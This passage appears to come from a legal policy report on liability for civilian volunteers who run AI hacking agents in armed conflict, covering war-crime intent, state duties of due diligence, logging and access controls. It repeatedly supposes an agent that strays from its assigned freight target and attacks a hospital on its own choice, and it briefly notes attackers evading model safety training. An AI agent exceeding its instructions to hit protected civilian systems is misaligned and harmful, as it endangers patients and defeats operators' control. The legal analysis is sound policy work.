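### When the operator commits a crime

Most of the war crimes relevant to hackers require intent. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers "intentionally directing attacks" against civilian objects or hospitals, and launching an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Under the Statute's general rule, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. ICC judges have interpreted "aware" to mean close to certain.

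A volunteer who tells her agent to shut down a hospital satisfies the requirement of intent, even if the agent works out how to do it. She does not satisfy it if she sends the agent to attack the freight system and it attacks a hospital when that fails, because the agent chose that target and she did not intend it. The cases in between depend on what she knew. If her agent had attacked hospitals on each of its last five runs and she launched it again unchanged, she would struggle to argue that she did not expect another such attack. If she noticed the attack on the hospital halfway through and gave the agent more time to finish, a prosecutor could argue that she intended the rest.

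Carelessness is not enough for a conviction, and at the ICC awareness of a mere risk is probably not enough either. But in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. That standard would suit AI agents better, because an operator's typical fault is launching an agent while knowing it might attack the wrong target. A national court whose law accepts recklessness could convict an operator whom the ICC would acquit.

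It is also unclear whether disrupting a booking system is an "attack" under criminal law. IHL's ban on operations against hospitals also covers milder interference, but the war crime refers to attacks. A volunteer who deliberately blocked the hospital's bookings for an afternoon would have broken IHL but might not have committed a war crime.

The ICC prosecutor has signalled an interest in cyber cases. The Office of the Prosecutor released its *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute* (2025) for public comment in March 2025 and published the final policy on 3 December. The American Society of International Law describes it as the first major policy response by an international prosecuting authority to the effects of new technology on its work. According to Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes*, the policy shows that the Statute is technology-neutral,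 so it applies to cyber activity as it does to other conduct.

Chatham House notes that the ICC can try an individual without attributing her conduct to a state, so a prosecutor would not have to prove her link to the ministry. Ukraine's security service says it is submitting evidence to the court about attacks on Kyivstar, the country's largest telecom operator. The service blames the attacks on Sandworm, a military unit, so the evidence does not show how the court would treat a volunteer.

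People who help the volunteer commit a crime can be liable too, but under the Rome Statute they must act for the purpose of facilitating it. Chatham House thinks the heads of Russian hosting companies that provide essential services for military attacks on Ukraine could meet the conditions for liability. An AI company that sold the volunteer access without knowing what she was doing would not meet them.

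Domestic computer crime law covers far more of what operators do. It usually requires intentional access without permission, but not intent to reach a particular victim. Britain's Computer Misuse Act expressly provides that the intent need not relate to any particular computer, and recklessness is enough for the offence of impairing a computer's operation. Under such a law, a volunteer who sends an agent to break into State B's systems cannot easily escape conviction by showing that the agent chose the hospital.

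Computer crime law is a poor way to enforce IHL, though, because it makes breaking into an army's freight system as criminal as breaking into a hospital. It therefore gives the volunteer no reason to choose the target that IHL permits.

### What State A owes if it gave no orders

The Geneva Conventions require states to respect IHL and "ensure respect" for it in all circumstances. The duty to ensure respect covers private people under a state's authority, including those whose conduct is not attributable to the state. It is a duty of due diligence, so State A breaches it only when it fails to take feasible measures, not whenever a volunteer violates IHL. According to Rodenhäuser, how much the state must do depends on how foreseeable and grave the violations were, what the state knew, what means it had and how much influence it had over the people concerned.

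On this approach, a ministry that runs a channel with a hundred thousand followers owes more than a government whose citizen hacks alone and unnoticed. The ministry can tell followers what IHL forbids, and warn them of the penalties, on the same channel where they look for targets. Once it knows that some followers use AI agents, it can also foresee that a few agents will stray from their intended targets. It should at least tell operators to keep the agents away from hospitals and not to leave them unattended.

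State A must also not encourage violations. If a minister urges patriots to shut down State B's hospitals, State A has broken IHL whether or not anyone responds. In the *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for giving the contras a manual that encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law, although it did not attribute the contras' own violations to the United States. Rodenhäuser would treat supplying tools or information for use against civilian targets in the same way. On that view, a ministry that gave volunteers an agent with hospitals among its default targets would be in breach before anyone ran it.

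This is often the easier case for State B to prove, because the minister's words are public and State B need not trace the agent or show that the volunteer was listening. The remedy is smaller, however, because State A is responsible for the encouragement and not for everything the agent did. The ban does not cover encouraging lawful operations, so the minister may call for attacks on the freight system if it is a military objective.

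State A also has duties to its own volunteers. Additional Protocol I requires a party to protect civilians under its control, as far as feasible, from the dangers of military operations. Greipl and colleagues say that governments should consider this rule carefully before promoting digital tools that could expose much of the population to attack. They think the duty of constant care also suggests that a party must at least warn the civilians it recruits. For example, an app for reporting enemy movements should warn people of the risks when they download, install and use it, and explain how to reduce them.

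Warning children is not enough, because IHL requires states to take all feasible measures to keep them out of hostilities. Greipl and colleagues suggest limiting children's access to certain digital tools. States should clearly keep children away from hacking programs like NoName057(16)'s, which anyone can download and which rewards users with ranks and prizes.

### States that host the volunteer, the server or the AI company

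The United Nations group of government experts also agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. The idea comes from the *Corfu Channel* case about the mines off Albania. Chatham House reports that most states that have published their views regard due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. The United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand deny that it is customary law. The states that accept the obligation have not settled whether it applies only when a state knows of the activity or also when it should have known, or whether a state must prevent harm as well as stop it.

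Suppose the volunteer lives in State C, which is outside the war. State C has authority over her, so its duty to ensure respect for IHL applies to her, whatever its view of the wider principle. If State B sends State C good evidence that she is launching agents against hospitals, State C should investigate and stop her. If the army's freight system is a military objective, her attack on it breaks no rule of IHL, so the duty to ensure respect does not require State C to intervene. State C could still prosecute her under its own computer crime law, and may have to act if the attack infringes State B's rights in some other way.

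If State C hosts only the rented server, it will probably not know about the attack until somebody reports it. It should have a contact point for such reports and the legal power to make the hosting company preserve the records and cut the agent off. Its response can reasonably be limited to those steps, but it should be quick. A state that ignored a detailed report for five days while the agent kept working would have little excuse.

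The state that hosts the AI company has the weakest duty, because the company has sold access to a general service, the volunteer is abroad, and even the company may not know what she is doing. But a state's duty depends partly on the means available to it, and governments have shown that they can act fast. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe a United States export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models in June 2026, which in effect disabled them for every customer. Lawfare reported that the models returned on 1 July. A government with that power could ask a company to close one account used to attack hospitals.

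Tsagourias (2016), in *Non-state actors, ungoverned spaces and international responsibility for cyber acts*, explains that due diligence depends on a state's capacity, so a government that has lost control of a region is not responsible for failing to stop hackers there. His example is the Islamic State group's hacking from parts of Syria that the government no longer controlled. He proposes making armed groups directly responsible if they effectively govern territory and people, but he accepts that this would not cover groups that exist only online. A volunteer in such a region could be prosecuted only for her own crimes, and only if someone were able to arrest her.

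France and Switzerland say that a victim may take countermeasures against a state that breaches its duty of due diligence. If they are right, European countries attacked by NoName could take countermeasures against Russia for tolerating the group, without proving that Russia runs it. These countries would still have to show that Russia knew and could have acted. Proving that it could have acted would not be hard, because Russia has shown no sign of investigating the large amount of cybercrime that comes from its territory.

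A victim state can sometimes also plead necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The victim state does not have to prove that another state was responsible for the danger. The plea might excuse remotely disabling a server in State C that was shutting down intensive care units, but not one that was slowing a ministry's website.

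### Suppression and prosecution

All states must make grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions a crime, search for suspects, and either try them or hand them over to another state that will. They must suppress other violations too, though they have more choice about how. These duties apply to State A even when the victim is the enemy. Rodenhäuser says a government may not ignore hacking that breaks IHL just because it harms an adversary. A law allowing citizens to hack the enemy would also be a problem unless it required them to respect IHL.

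State A could therefore decide not to prosecute the attack on the freight system, but it may not ignore a deliberate attack on the hospital. A separate offence for cyber operations that violate IHL would let State A punish attacks on hospitals without treating every volunteer as a criminal. Greipl and colleagues say that states are obliged to have such an offence.

State A may be unwilling to investigate, since a government that depends on volunteers has little to gain from arresting them. The duty is still worth insisting on, because a refusal to investigate is easier to prove than a secret order and is itself a breach of State A's obligations.

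### Enrolment, warnings and codes of conduct

Greipl and colleagues advise states to keep civilians away from hostilities where they can and, if they use them anyway, to enrol them in the armed forces or at least tell them the risks and the rules. Enrolment would best address the problem of agents that go beyond their instructions, because State A could no longer say that it had only asked for an attack on the freight system. State A would also have to train the volunteer and supervise her use of agents.

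Enrolment is a good policy for a state like Ukraine, which recruits openly and wants its volunteers protected from prosecution. It does nothing about the groups that cause most concern, because governments that want deniability will not enrol anyone.

Warnings take little effort, and states have used them before. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, an American government agency told "patriotic hackers" that their activity was a crime the government did not condone. Some states have reportedly warned their citizens against joining the cyber war over Ukraine. KillNet and the IT Army both accepted the ICRC's rules, which suggests that a public code can reach even hostile groups, although a group that accepts a code may not follow it.

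Codes written for people will need added rules on how to supervise, limit and stop agents. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable equivalent of the red cross, which would identify the systems of hospitals and other protected services. Operators could configure their agents to avoid systems that carry it. The emblem would help protect these systems from careless operators, but a group that wanted to attack hospitals could use it to find them.

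### Recording what operators ask for

The kind of launch record Saito and colleagues propose could clear the volunteer as well as incriminate her. Csernatoni and Pawlak want organisations to log what agents do while they run. Investigators would need both records to separate harm the operator requested from harm the agent caused on its own.

The main objection is that neither kind of log would exist for a volunteer who runs a model on her own computer. People with the most to hide have the most reason to run models this way, so logging would mainly collect the instructions of ordinary customers and reduce their privacy.

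Given these objections, logging cannot be the main safeguard, but it could still be useful. Russian intelligence hackers and the group in Changsha used Claude although Anthropic could watch them. That may partly reflect what Anthropic is able to see, but it also suggests that serious hackers will accept some exposure to get a better model. A modest rule would require companies to keep launch instructions for agents that use hacking tools and to release those instructions only under a court order. Courts would gain useful evidence in cases that pass through a company, with less loss of privacy.

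### Controls on access to models and computing

Csernatoni and Pawlak think Europe relies too much on the companies that develop models. Attackers can use prompts to get around a model's safety training, and a government can press a company to loosen the limits on its models. The EU's AI Act regulates particular uses of AI and has no separate category for agents. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which may include some of the most dangerous hacking agents.

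Under one proposal, oversight would continue after a product reaches the market. Organisations that use agents would monitor them as they run, restrict what they can do, report serious failures and be able to suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. The EU would also press for international red lines against autonomous cyber operations on hospitals and other critical civilian infrastructure. High-risk deployments would need political approval and a documented risk assessment.

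Most of this would not affect the volunteer directly. A company that uses an agent to manage its email can follow monitoring rules, but a volunteer who launches one to attack a foreign army has no reason to. The rules would do more to protect her victims and to stop outsiders from turning a company's agents against it. The red lines would bind only the states that accepted them, though a government that had promised not to send agents against hospitals would find it harder to excuse volunteers who did.

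Their proposal about what agents depend on is more relevant, because large operations need access to models, rented computing, hosting and ways to pay for them. Csernatoni and Pawlak want rules on who may obtain high-risk access, how companies detect suspicious use and what legal authority is needed to cut off a hostile user. Running a model locally avoids the access rules but not always the other controls. NoName, for example, depended on servers that police could disrupt. A single volunteer with a capable computer at home needs much less of this infrastructure.

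Controls also hinder defenders, who use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. And they weaken once a tool is public. ARTEX, for example, spread after its official copy was taken down. Access controls can slow down volunteers and make large campaigns more expensive, but they cannot keep agents away from a determined individual for long.

### Holding states to account for sheltering hackers

Chatham House doubts that states will agree to loosen the tests for attribution, since those that use proxies benefit from the current tests. It thinks holding states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers on their territory would be more productive. Unlike logging and access controls, this approach can still apply after a volunteer takes her model off the company's servers. She still lives in a country with police and courts, and whether they acted does not depend on where her agent ran.

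Chatham House points to the Financial Action Task Force as a model. This intergovernmental body assesses countries' defences against financial crime and publicly lists those with serious deficiencies. A comparable body for hacking could examine whether a state has suitable laws, answers requests for help and investigates groups that others report to it. Chatham House also suggests adding responsibility for sheltering hackers to existing work, including the International Law Commission's study of due diligence and discussions of the UN Convention against Cybercrime.

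The comparison with financial crime is only partly encouraging. A listing by the Task Force hurts a country because banks everywhere become wary of it, and it is unclear who would react the same way to a list of states that shelter hackers. Russia, already under heavy sanctions, would have little more to lose. Such a list could have more effect on countries that host servers or volunteers through neglect and care about their reputation. Some of these countries would need money and training to investigate cyberattacks properly.
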